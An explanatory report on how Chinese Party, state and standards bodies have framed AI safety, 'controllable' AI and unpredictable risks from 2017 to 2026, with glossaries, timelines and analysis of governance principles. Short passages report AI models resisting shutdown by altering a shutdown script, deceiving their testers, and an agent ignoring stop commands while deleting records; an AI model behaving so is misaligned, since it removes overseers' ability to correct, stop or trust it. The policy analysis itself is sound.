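# How the Chinese government has framed AI safety and the unforeseen risks of advanced AI

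## Who speaks for the Chinese state on AI, and what the key words mean

Since 2017 the Chinese government has issued plans, rules and diplomatic statements on artificial intelligence (AI). Its officials present AI as a source of growth and national strength, but they also warn of harms that nobody can yet name, or whose likelihood nobody can estimate. They call such harms "unpredictable", "potential" or "uncertain", and "unforeseen risk" covers all three in plain English. Between 2019 and early 2024, officials and their advisers proposed ways to govern a technology with such risks. Since then, they have written more openly about AI systems that people might be unable to stop.

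No single text sets out the Chinese position. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) notes that China still has no dedicated national AI law. The position is instead spread across Party resolutions, ministry rules, technical standards, speeches and signed essays, written by people of very unequal rank. In *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, Wang (2025) complains that foreign analysts often overstate the authority of what they read.

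### The speakers, from the top down

The Communist Party directs the state, so its leaders have the most authority to speak for it. Wang gives the most weight to texts that leaders approve together: Party Congress reports, five-year plans, and the communiqués of the Central Committee's full meetings, or plenums. A congress report takes about a year to draft and draws several thousand suggestions for revision, and disagreements are settled before it is published. In *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk for the Beijing-based AI safety group Concordia AI, Kwan Yee Ng also ranks plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what the leadership thinks. AI safety entered these documents in July 2024, when the Third Plenum called for systems to oversee it.

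Speeches by Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, come just below, along with the study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials. The Politburo's April 2025 session on AI was its first on the subject since 2018, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issues national plans, and its ministries speak for their own fields. The science and technology ministry speaks on research and its ethics, and the foreign ministry speaks to the rest of the world. A foreign ministry statement is good evidence of what Chinese diplomats will argue for, but not of what Chinese companies have to do.

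The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and AI services, matters more to that company. It is also the office of a Party commission, so it belongs to both the state and Party hierarchies. Ng credits it with leading the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the technical texts. Its drafters include companies and universities as well as officials. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of a 2024 TC260 document, lists Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security among the drafters. In September 2026 TC260 published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance,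 according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credits the same text to "the Chinese government", which isn't quite wrong but overstates the standards committee's rank.

Official expert committees advise the ministries that appoint them; one under the science ministry wrote the 2019 governance principles. Outside advisers have no such official role. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences leads a group that has published three versions of a model AI law, which Concordia AI calls influential but not an official draft. Lu Chuanying, who teaches international relations at Tongji University, has written about AI as a national security problem in a magazine run by the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Wang calls signed articles of this sort "semi-authoritative",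 meaning that an influential person holds the view and a Party outlet will print it, but the leadership has not adopted it.

### What each kind of text binds anyone to do

| Text | Who issues it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Party decision | Central Committee | Party members and officials, who must turn it into policy |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Everyone within its scope; none yet deals with AI as a whole |
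| Departmental rule ("measures") | CAC, often with other ministries | Companies and others within its scope |
| National standard | State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration | Nobody by itself if voluntary; everyone within its scope if mandatory |
| Technical document or framework | TC260 | Nobody directly |
| Position paper or diplomatic initiative | Usually the foreign ministry | Nobody at home |
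| Speech or signed essay | A leader, minister or scholar | Nobody directly; officials heed it according to the speaker's rank |

A plenum resolution binds the officials who regulate companies, not the companies themselves. Wang describes how Party committees study central decisions in regular sessions, how inspectors test the committees on those decisions, and how the Party checks its own regulatory documents against the leadership's line. The resolution of July 2024 was therefore certain to lead to something. Concordia AI said the same in *AI Safety in China* (2025), its review of the previous year, but acknowledged that outsiders could not tell what the result would be. By January 2025, TC260 had a draft list of new standards, including some on loss of control.

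The word "voluntary" can also mislead. TC260's 2024 document on generative AI is neither a law nor a national standard, but a developer who ignored it would have had trouble launching a public chatbot. CAC measures of July 2023 require developers to register public chatbots, and as part of registration they test the model against a bank of questions on the risks in TC260's document. Provincial and national regulators must both approve the result. Concordia AI counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

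TC260's document has since become a full national standard, which took effect on 1 November 2025, according to China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese political language. It is doubtful that regulators can enforce the document's tougher measures while companies release models so fast, according to a note in CSET's translation of the final *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that China has also begun to draft a mandatory standard for AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

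Chinese state documents called "Opinions" (意见) give official direction, although the English word suggests a personal view. National Law Review's *China Issues “Opinions on Promoting the Deep Integration of Technological Innovation* (2026) explains that they convey priorities without the binding force of a law, regulation or measure. When the Supreme People's Court issued Opinions on AI disputes in September 2026, it told judges how to apply existing statutes but created no new ones.

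### Safety, security and *anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety", freedom from accidents, and "security", protection from threats, including political ones. Take the Third Plenum's line on AI, 建立人工智能安全监管制度. A translator can write:

- Institute oversight systems to ensure the *safety* of AI.
- Institute oversight systems to ensure the *security* of AI.

The first version sounds like an order to look for systems that malfunction, mislead their users or do things their makers never intended. The second sounds more like a search for hackers, hostile states and stolen models, and in China also for content that threatens Party rule. The Chinese sentence can be read either way. Concordia AI points out that official translators chose "safety" here, after using "security" in some earlier documents. That choice may reflect how Beijing wants foreigners to understand the policy.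 It isn't evidence that the policy changed, because the Chinese word stayed the same and the plenum placed the line alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

Translators vary between "security" and "safety", and sometimes depart from the drafters' own English wording. TC260's English title for its 2024 document was "Basic security requirements". CSET changed "security" to "safety" because it judged that the drafters were mostly concerned with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper"* (2019) uses "security" even in a passage that starts from Asimov's laws of robotics.

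The best way to tell what an author means by *anquan* is to look at the risks listed under it. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has a single list of *anquan* risks that includes models that invent facts, models that deceive the people testing them, and foreign export controls that cut off the supply of chips. An English-speaking writer would probably treat these as three separate specialties. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* similarly covers both people's physical safety and censorship of criticism of the Party.

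China Media Project warns against assuming international agreement whenever a Chinese company pledges "AI safety", because China's generative AI standard lists 31 risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" first. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whom China Media Project criticises, argues that the same ambiguous term has begun to include international concerns about catastrophe. Both can be right, because the term can cover both censorship and the loss of human control over AI, and officials have never had to choose between these meanings.

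### Controllable, aligned, out of control

"Controllable" (可控) is the official requirement that people can direct, correct and stop an AI system. It usually appears in the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable". In a note on models that reportedly refused to shut down and altered the shutdown script to keep working, TC260 asks whether operators can still control and interrupt such systems. But the word had an earlier use in Chinese technology policy, where "secure and controllable" equipment meant equipment that foreigners could not cut off or tamper with. When the state security minister, Chen Yixin, used the three-part phrase in an April 2025 essay, Concordia AI took it to suggest concern about AI escaping control. The phrase is weak evidence of that concern, since officials apply it to technology in general.

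Chinese and Western writing share some other terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Alignment (对齐) means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend. TC260 uses the term in that sense, and also warns that false or biased training data can damage a model's alignment with values and lead to illegal output. Illegal output in China includes some political speech, so what alignment requires depends on whose intentions the engineer has in mind.

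Loss of control (失控) occurs when an AI system acts against human direction and people cannot correct or stop it. It can be small in scale and pose no threat to human survival, as when an agent deletes a company's records and ignores the command to stop. Existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. TC260 comes close to this idea when it refers to "catastrophic risks" and to risks to human "survival and development", a vaguer phrase that could cover harms much less severe than extinction. Lu Chuanying is more explicit and wants existential risk from AI on the national security agenda.

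### Why officials repeat themselves

Chinese state statements on AI repeat the same phrases. The Party calls a fixed phrase like this a *tifa* (提法, "formulation"), and China Media Project (2012) describes *tifa* as "always used deliberately, never profligately". According to Wang, leaders first argue over a policy in internal papers. Once they agree, they sum up the decision in a phrase and publish it through the Party press, and lower-ranking officials repeat it word for word to show that they accept the decision. An official who rewords the phrase may seem to want a different policy, and one who omits it may seem to be resisting.

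A speech made of old phrases mostly shows that the speaker is disciplined about using approved wording. But a new word can mean that leaders have decided something. In 2013, for example, they changed their description of the market's role in the economy from "fundamental" to "decisive", which stood for a whole programme of reform.

"Development and security", the formula that matters most for AI, took six years to settle. It means that the Party will pursue growth and protection from harm together and sacrifice neither for the other. From 2002, the rule had been that development came first. Wang traces how Xi began trying out phrases in 2014 that gave security equal priority, and how the 2015 plenum and the next five-year plan still put development first. The leadership endorsed an "integrated approach to development and security" only in 2020, which shows that even Xi could give speeches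 for years without changing the collective position. Chinese newspapers used the phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021.

Development also kept its rank. TC260's 2026 framework gives equal weight to development and security and, in the same sentence, calls AI innovation the "first" task (第一要务), the term Xi used for development in his 2022 congress report. A Chinese official would recognise both as set formulas that he may not drop, even though they seem contradictory to an outsider.

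The practical method is to set aside the standard formulas and examine the rest of a statement. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered questions about American warnings over AI. He repeated these formulas, giving development and security equal emphasis, holding to the "bottom line" and promising AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable". He also said that governments should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", which is the part to compare with earlier statements.

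The method has limits. Wang warns against counting how often a word occurs in one document, a habit that the Central Party School's newspaper criticised in 2012. Silence is also hard to interpret at the time. In 2014, no outsider could have known that Xi's new phrases were failing. The same caution applies to the Politburo session of April 2025, where Xi spoke of "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI. Concordia AI believes this was the government's first use of those words about AI, but whether they amount to a new official line depends on who repeats them.

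### Outline, 2017 to 2026

- July 2017: The State Council issues the New Generation AI Development Plan.
- October 2018: The Politburo holds a study session on AI.
- June 2019: An expert committee under the science ministry publishes eight governance principles.
- September 2021: The same committee publishes ethical norms for AI.
- March 2022: The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect.
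- January 2023: The CAC's rules on deepfakes take effect.
- July 2023: The CAC and other agencies issue interim measures on generative AI.
- October 2023: China announces its Global AI Governance Initiative.
- February 2024: TC260 publishes its technical document on generative AI.
- July 2024: The Third Plenum calls for AI safety oversight systems.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes Framework 1.0.
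- November 2024: China and the United States agree to keep nuclear weapons under human control.
- April 2025: The Politburo holds its second study session on AI.
- July 2025: China announces its Global AI Governance Action Plan.
- September 2025: TC260 publishes Framework 2.0.
- November 2025: The national standard on generative AI takes effect.
- May 2026: The CAC and two other agencies issue a policy on AI agents.
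- September 2026: The Supreme People's Court issues its Opinions on AI disputes, and TC260 publishes Framework 3.0.

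## How official texts described risks that could not be foreseen

When a Chinese official calls the risks of AI "unpredictable", he could have any of four things in mind:

- Future abilities: nobody knows what later systems will be able to do.
- Present behaviour: engineers can't always tell how a system they have already built will act, such as a self-driving car on a kind of road it never met in training.
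- Social effects: the system works as its makers intended, but nobody knows what it will do to jobs, courts or family life.
- Misuse: nobody knows what criminals, terrorists or hostile governments will do with it.

Unforeseen behavior by an AI system and unforeseen effects on society call for different remedies. A regulator can learn a lot about how a self-driving car behaves by testing it, but not what will happen to taxi drivers. Officials seldom said which kind of risk they meant, so readers have to infer it from context. In 2017 they wrote mostly about social effects, and by 2023 they were also discussing machines that people might fail to understand or stop.

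### The 2017 plan

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 is mainly an industrial plan. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The opening chapter covers international competition, economic growth and better public services before risks. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) translates the first sentence on risks as "The uncertainties [不确定性] in the development of AI create new challenges."

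The State Council's *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017) then named four problems that AI might cause: changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy, and challenges to the norms of international relations. The English version describes the second as an "impact on legal and social theories", but the Chinese term 社会伦理 means "social ethics". The four problems are mostly social effects, though an invasion of privacy can also be misuse. None of them requires a machine to do something its makers didn't expect.

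The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan treats AI as a possible source of disorder, listing social stability among the things it could affect. One paragraph earlier, the plan describes AI as a tool for keeping order that would track "group cognition and psychological changes" so that the government could react in time.

The 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan called for "forward-looking prevention" (前瞻预防). Its chapter on "guarantee measures" partly explains how officials could prevent risks they could not yet foresee. They should forecast where the technology is going, assess its hazards, build an early-warning system and prepare for emergencies. In the near term they should concentrate on employment, and in the long term on social ethics.

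Two passages deal with the machines themselves. The State Council wanted tests that would cover the complexity, risk, uncertainty and interpretability of AI products and systems. The uncertainty here is in the systems, so this passage is about present behaviour. The State Council also wanted research with other countries on 机器人异化, which Creemers and his co-translators translate as "robot alienation". 异化 is the Chinese term for alienation in Marx's sense, in which something that people have made comes to rule over them. Applied to robots, it might mean that machines turn against their makers, or that people lose their sense of purpose once machines do their work. The State Council did not define the term, and it is too vague to tell whether this passage is also about present behaviour.

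The risk passages hardly mention future AI abilities, even though the research chapter sets them as goals. In that chapter, the State Council asked scientists to develop hybrid human-machine intelligence whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). It did not discuss what might go wrong if they succeeded.

### Xi's "potential risks"

Xi Jinping raised the risks of AI on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo heard a lecture on the technology from Gao Wen of Peking University. According to the state media summary in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi called for "the analysis and prevention of potential risks in the development of AI". He gave the matter one sentence, in a passage on smart cities, policing and public services. Most of his other remarks were about winning the technological competition. He urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land"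 at the frontier of research, and evidently did not see the unknowns there as a reason to slow down.

"Potential" is the weakest of the official words because it means only that the harm has not happened yet. Even a predictable risk can be called potential, such as flooding in a town that floods every ten years. Xi called for research on legal, ethical and social issues in his next sentence, which suggests that he had social effects in mind, but the phrase is too vague to show which risks he meant.

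The remark matters mostly because Xi made it. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, describes how Party staff can spend months preparing a study session, with up to three dress rehearsals. The sessions usually confirm and broadcast a view that the leader already holds. The same article compares the 2018 session with the one in April 2025, where Xi called for "technology monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". The article describes this as much more specific than previous policy statements. It was more specific than what Xi said in 2018, but the State Council had already asked for early warning and emergency planning in 2017. Xi's 2025 speech put his own authority behind the idea.

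### The 2019 principles

The first of these texts to connect unforeseen risk with more capable machines came from a committee of experts. On 17 June 2019 the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee, which advised the science ministry, published eight principles for "responsible" AI. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives them in full:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve the common well-being of humanity and conform to human values.
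2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias from data, algorithms and products.
3. Inclusivity and sharing: AI should narrow the gaps between regions, help disadvantaged groups adapt, and not lead to monopolies over data.
4. Privacy: people should be able to withdraw permission to use their data.
5. Safety and controllability: AI systems should become more transparent, explainable and reliable.
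6. Shared responsibility: developers, users and beneficiaries should each know what they answer for.
7. Open collaboration: countries should seek a broad consensus on governance while respecting one another's practices.
8. Agile governance: the authorities should keep revising their methods as the technology changes.

Most of this would fit into an ethics code from almost any country, but the end of the eighth principle is unusual. There, the committee told everyone involved in AI to "continue to research and anticipate potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI". The committee wrote this instruction about future abilities more than three years before the release of ChatGPT, when the State Council's own passages on risk dealt mainly with jobs and ethics.

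The fifth principle concerns how AI systems behave now. The committee wanted developers to "gradually" make these systems possible to audit, supervise and trace, which amounts to admitting that existing systems fell short. Under the sixth principle, the committee said that people should be told of "possible risks and impacts" when AI is in use, but developers can only warn of risks they have thought of.

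### From the ethics paper to the Security Council

In 2022 China submitted a position paper on the ethical governance of AI to the United Nations, a year after one on military AI. Zhang Jun, China's UN ambassador, later said that the two papers made proposals on strategic security, military policy, legal ethics, technical security, rule-making and international cooperation. But *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a later Chinese submission on military AI, lists the same six subjects in the same order when describing the military paper alone. Zhang's summary therefore gives little basis for placing the ethics paper under any of the four meanings. Still, by 2022 China's diplomats were presenting AI ethics as a subject in its own right, and Zhang put ethics first when he spoke to the Security Council.

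Ambassador Zhang spoke on 18 July 2023 at the UN Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. In *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), he began with the benefits of AI in research, medicine and driving. He then listed worries about privacy, false information, inequality and employment, and singled out misuse by terrorists and extremists as a threat to international peace. He said AI was still at an early stage and was a "double edged sword" whose effects would depend on how people used and regulated it. He also offered five principles.

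On putting ethics first, Zhang made his strongest claim: "The potential impacts of AI may exceed human cognitive boundaries." He said people therefore had to regulate AI to stop it "turning into a runaway wild horse", a stock Chinese image for something out of control. He proposed building up ethical norms, laws and policies gradually, with each country free to adapt them to its own "national conditions". That seems a modest response to the risk he described. If the effects of AI exceed what people can grasp and spread across borders, it is hard to see why every country should be safe under rules of its own choosing.

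Zhang said that developing and applying AI involved "many uncertainties" and that safety was the bottom line. He wanted systems for warning of risks and responding to them, and he wanted governments to make sure that "risks beyond human control" and "autonomous machine killing" never occur. He said people should test AI throughout its life cycle so that "mankind has the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". He also said leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for what, and should avoid developing or using technologies that could have serious negative consequences.

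On fairness and inclusiveness, Zhang said developing countries should have equal access to AI and a greater say in decisions about it. He accused "a certain developed country", plainly the United States, of seeking "technological hegemony", forming exclusive clubs and maliciously obstructing the progress of others.

On openness, Zhang said that scientists, companies and governments should cooperate across borders, under the UN, and resist "decoupling". He also spoke of a "relative balance" between technological progress and safe use.

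Zhang said countries should use AI peacefully and for development, not to seek military hegemony or undermine another state's sovereignty. Zhang also said they should avoid misusing AI weapons, whether intentionally or not, and suggested that the Council study the effects of AI in conflicts.

The South China Morning Post ran two quite different stories about the speech, *China says AI should not become a ‘runaway horse’* and *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*. Zhang complained about American technology controls, but he could have done so without mentioning a stop button or asking companies to leave some technologies alone, and those demands would apply to Chinese companies too. These points count against a sceptic's view that he talked about safety in order to get a hearing for the complaint.

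Zhang touched on all four meanings. His opening list explicitly includes misuse and social effects, and the stop button applies to the behaviour of existing or future machines. The line about "cognitive boundaries" is ambiguous. It sounds like a warning about machines more intelligent than people, but the sentence is about the impacts of AI, and an ordinary technology can also have impacts too complicated for anyone to follow. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, briefed the same meeting and spoke more directly of AI "causing the extinction of humankind". Zhang thanked him for his insights but did not use the word "extinction" himself.

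### "Hard to know in advance"

Three months later China's foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), which became the country's standard diplomatic text on the subject. In the official English version, AI technologies bring "unpredictable risks and complicated challenges". The Chinese version, *全球人工智能治理倡议*, reads 难以预知的各种风险和复杂挑战, or more literally "all kinds of risks that are hard to know in advance, and complex challenges".

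The English wording overstates the difficulty and narrows the subject. "Unpredictable" suggests that nobody can predict the risks, while 难以 means only that they are hard to predict. The English word may also make an engineer think of a machine that behaves erratically, whereas the Chinese verb 预知 ("know in advance") concerns the limits of people's knowledge. The translators also dropped 各种 ("all kinds of"), which makes the Chinese phrase broader still. The phrase could cover new abilities, strange behaviour, social upheaval or misuse, and is too vague on its own to assign to any one of them.

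The rest of the initiative narrows the meaning a little. The ministry asked developers to improve the "explainability and predictability" of AI, which concerns present behaviour, and it warned of misuse by terrorists and criminal groups. Fudan University's *Advancing global AI governance through joint endeavors* (2025) also describes AI as carrying "significant uncertainty", and it lists the risks inherent in the technology itself first. Its example is the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing why a model produced a particular answer. But this is one commentary from two years later, so it can't settle what the ministry's drafters meant.

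### Risk with a number and uncertainty without one

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" for two different situations. In one, they know the probability of harm or can estimate it from experience. In the other, which Knight called uncertainty, they have no sound basis for estimating it.

Suppose an insurer has records of millions of car journeys, and finds that a certain kind of driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a crash that costs 200,000 yuan. The expected loss is the probability multiplied by the cost:

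0.001 × 200,000 = 200 yuan a year

The insurer charges somewhat more than 200 yuan and can stay in business without knowing who will crash. If he had no idea how likely a crash was, he could not calculate the expected loss, even with a more careful estimate of what a crash would cost.

Chinese officials generally use 风险, "risk", for both situations. The State Council's 2017 plan comes closest to separating them, because it lists "risk" and "uncertainty" as different properties for testers to examine, but it defines neither.

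The distinction helps show what a government can do about each kind of unforeseen harm. Present behaviour is the easiest to measure. Testers can run a system 10,000 times and count the failures, and the count is useful as long as the tests resemble real use. For social effects, a ministry can look at how earlier machines affected employment, though the comparison may be poor. Past rates of misuse are a weaker guide, since criminals change their methods when defences improve. Nobody can test future systems, because they don't exist yet.

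For future AI abilities, then, a government needs measures that don't depend on knowing the odds. Zhang asked for two such measures, a stop button and a "bottom line" that rules out certain outcomes however unlikely they are. Both suit real uncertainty better than the State Council's 2017 instruction to "minimize risk", which is hard to follow without a way to measure the risk.

The stop button only helps if somebody recognises the "critical moment" in time to press it. Zhang said in the same speech that the impacts of AI may exceed human understanding. If they do, people may not recognise that moment.

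### Black swans, grey rhinos and Davos

The Party uses two animal metaphors for dangers that people fail to prepare for. A "black swan", a term that the writer Nassim Taleb made popular, is an event that almost nobody expected. A "grey rhino", a term from the American author Michele Wucker, is a large, visible danger that people ignore until it does harm. Officials have no excuse for being unprepared for a grey rhino, as they might for a black swan. In January 2019, Xi told senior officials to be on the alert for black swans and to guard against grey rhinos.

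Speaking about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that if "this reckless competition among countries" continued, "then we will see a 'gray rhino'". *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), which quotes the warning, defines a grey rhino as "a blatant, severe, and ignored threat". Officials had for years called AI's risks uncertain and hard to foresee, a description that better fits a "black swan". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, compiled the memo to show that China wants to coordinate, so its selection of statements leans towards encouraging ones.

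Ding treated the competition as the foreseeable part. Anyone can see that governments in a hurry will skip precautions, even without knowing what the next generation of AI will be able to do. In the same speech he said that good rules would make AI an "Ali Baba's treasure cave" instead of a "Pandora's Box". Nobody knows what is in Pandora's box until somebody opens it. Together, his images describe a visible cause whose effects are still unknown.

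Attributing the danger to rivalry between governments puts more responsibility on them than warning of "unpredictable risks", because they can reduce the danger by agreement and can't claim afterwards that nobody warned them. Ding went on to ask for "robust rules" under the UN. He did not say which countries were being reckless, but his position suits Beijing, which can blame Washington for the rivalry. It applies to China as well. In 2017 the State Council said it wanted to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI, and in 2018 Xi wanted to "gain the initiative in global science and technology competition".

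### Is "unpredictable" just filler?

Calling a risk unforeseeable has some use if the official who says it also tells somebody to do something about the risk. Looking for such instructions is one way to test whether diplomats call risks "unpredictable" because the word sounds grave and commits them to nothing, as a sceptic might say.

| Text | Kind of unforeseen risk | Who should do what |
|---|---|---|
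| 2017 plan | Mostly social effects; some present behaviour | Officials should forecast, assess hazards and build early warning |
| Xi's 2018 remarks | Too vague; perhaps social effects | Officials should analyse and prevent "potential risks" |
| 2019 principles | Future abilities; present behaviour | Everyone involved in AI should research and anticipate risks |
| Zhang's 2023 speech | All four | Governments should set up warning and testing; companies should avoid some risky technologies |
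| October 2023 initiative | Too vague in the opening; later present behaviour and misuse | Developers should make AI more predictable and keep it under human control |

Each of these texts contains at least one duty, but some duties are much weightier than others. The 2017 plan has the firmest, because in it the State Council gave orders to its own ministries. It set up an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan, called for annual assessments of progress, and set 2025 as the date by which China should be able to assess and control AI's safety risks. However, officials could satisfy much of this by writing reports.

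The 2019 committee gave the most specific instruction about advanced AI but had the least power to enforce it. AGORA's *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes the eight principles as "aspirational". The committee addressed them to "various parties" without naming any and set no penalty, so a company that did no research on the risks of advanced AI would have broken no rule. Xi's 2018 sentence had more authority, since every official in China had reason to heed it, but the published summary gave none of them a particular task.

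Zhang's speech wasn't binding either, but some of his requests are concrete enough to check. An inspector can find out whether an AI system has a working off switch and whether a company has named the person responsible for the system. Zhang also asked for "enhanced risk awareness", which an inspector can't check.

The October 2023 initiative is the strongest evidence for the sceptical view. The word "unpredictable" (难以预知) appears only in its opening paragraph, as a reason for countries to cooperate, and the ministry attached no task to it. The word has since become a set phrase. In November 2025, China (2025) submitted the initiative to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development with that word unchanged, although Xi had by then switched to "unprecedented".

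In its later submission on military AI, China repeated the State Council's 2017 phrase about reducing risk as far as possible, 最大限度降低风险, but used it to introduce a new task. It asked armed forces to assess risks in advance, train their personnel and take steps to limit proliferation.

At the March 2024 session of China's top political advisory body in Beijing, Zhang said that China should promote regulation because AI "still has a lot of uncertainty", Zhao reports in *China’s UN envoy calls for ‘forward-looking’ AI research and regulation*. Zhang pointed to the United States, where companies rather than the government control many aspects of the technology. He also said that China should invest more in AI research.

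## The principles proposed for governing under uncertainty

Chinese officials and their advisers proposed six main principles for governing AI without knowing what harm it would do: ethics first, tiered management, early warning, agile governance, lasting human control and bottom-line thinking. Nearly all of them appear in one policy document from March 2022, which covers science in general, including AI, medicine and the life sciences. Each principle still requires some knowledge, but they differ a good deal in how much.

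### Ethics first

"Ethics first" means that ethical norms and reviews should precede and guide research and deployment. *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), issued by the General Offices of the CCP Central Committee and the State Council, lists it first among its requirements for scientists. These offices serve the Party leadership and the cabinet, so they outrank the expert committee that wrote the 2019 principles. China Justice Observer's *China Regulates Norms of Science and Technology* (2022) describes the *Opinions* as China's first national-level guiding document on science and technology ethics.

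Under the procedure, a university, hospital or company that works on AI sets up an ethics committee, and researchers need a risk assessment or a review before they begin. A national commission lists high-risk activities. Anyone planning one of these has to register it, and outside experts check the committee's decision. If researchers break the rules, the authorities can order a halt to the work, take back their funding and temporarily bar them from government-funded projects.

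Reviewing a project before it starts suits medicine well. A doctor who proposes a drug trial can say who will take the drug, how much they will take and roughly what might go wrong. An AI laboratory's committee has less information, because the laboratory may not know what a model can do until after training, and the people harmed may be strangers who never agreed to take part. A review at the start will catch careless handling of personal records but will probably miss an ability that nobody expected.

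Wu, Huang and Gong (2020), in *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China*, want engineers to turn ethical principles into software specifications and apply them at every stage, from defining the task to running the finished system, redesigning and retraining any model that fails its tests. They also explain why testing is never complete. Testers look for changes to inputs that are too small for a person to notice but still mislead the model, for instance into ignoring pedestrians at a crossing. There are so many possible changes that testers can try only a tiny share. A mathematical proof could cover them all, but proving even simple properties of a neural network is an NP-complete problem, and no known method for such problems reliably stays fast as the network grows.

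In 2022 the General Offices also told scientists to "objectively assess and prudently deal with uncertainties". Later rules on ethics reviews use almost the same words in CSET's translation. A committee must therefore decide for itself how prudent to be when it doesn't know the odds, and it belongs to the institution that wants the project to go ahead. In April 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments set separate rules for AI ethics reviews in *Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Review and Service Measures (Trial)* (2026).

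### Tiers and categories

Tiered and category-based management sets the strictness of oversight by level of risk and type of use, so a surgical robot would face stricter oversight than a film recommender. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in a Hong Kong journal, gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that people who want early, strict and across-the-board regulation treat AI as one thing and overlook how much systems differ in maturity, ability and use.

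The World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai issued *WAIC Artificial Intelligence Security and Rule of Law Guidelines (2019)* (2019) on 30 August 2019. The guidelines proposed "differentiated" (分类) policies that would address a few problems each year, starting with algorithms, data, intellectual property, employment and legal liability. They also called for data rules whose strictness varied by level and by use. The guidelines were not binding, but they show that the idea of differentiated policy was circulating in China well before ChatGPT.

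To put a system in a tier, officials have to rank its risks before harm occurs. That is easy enough for a program with one job, such as scoring loan applications, but much harder for a general-purpose model, which might help one user with chemistry homework and another with making poison. Officials can sort such models by ability instead, as Beijing's city government proposed in 2023. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* reports that the city wanted security assessments for models with "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning models that could influence public opinion on a large scale. Officials had chosen an ability they already feared, so this criterion by itself would not cover a model with a dangerous skill in biology but no large audience.

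The Shanghai drafters made some provision for harms that fit no category. They thought that "black box" algorithms would lead to a "loss of control over technology". They wanted anyone at fault to pay for the harm. They also wanted insurance to spread the cost of hazards that were impossible to predict when the product was new, so that victims could be compensated even if nobody had been careless.

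However, insurers need to know the odds of an accident as much as regulators do. Insurance could cover moderate accidents, especially once enough had occurred to estimate how often they happen. It would not help with a catastrophe whose losses exceeded the insurer's reserves.

### Early warning

The General Offices wanted institutions to track new technologies and analyse the legal conflicts, social risks and ethical problems that might follow. In May 2023 the Party's National Security Commission adopted guidelines on a national system of risk monitoring and early warning, which covers far more than AI. In April 2025 Xi asked for monitoring of AI itself and for new AI laws, as CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) records.

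Early warning depends on knowing what to measure and on having enough time between the sign and the harm. A labour ministry that tracks job advertisements for translators may get months of notice before unemployment rises, while a bank whose trading system fails may get only seconds. In *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, Xue (2026) recommends "runtime monitoring", or watching a system while people use it, as one way to turn values such as fairness into requirements that engineers can measure. Monitoring gives officials more recent information than a test done last year, but it covers only what the engineers chose to measure.

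### Agile governance

Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, chairs the expert committee that wrote the 2019 principles. He is also the best-known Chinese advocate of agile governance, which means issuing narrow or provisional rules early and revising them as the technology and its harms become known. Hua traces the idea to a World Economic Forum white paper of January 2018 in *Agile Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*. Xue's committee adopted it in 2019, and in 2022 the General Offices told officials to adjust their methods and ethical norms "dynamically".

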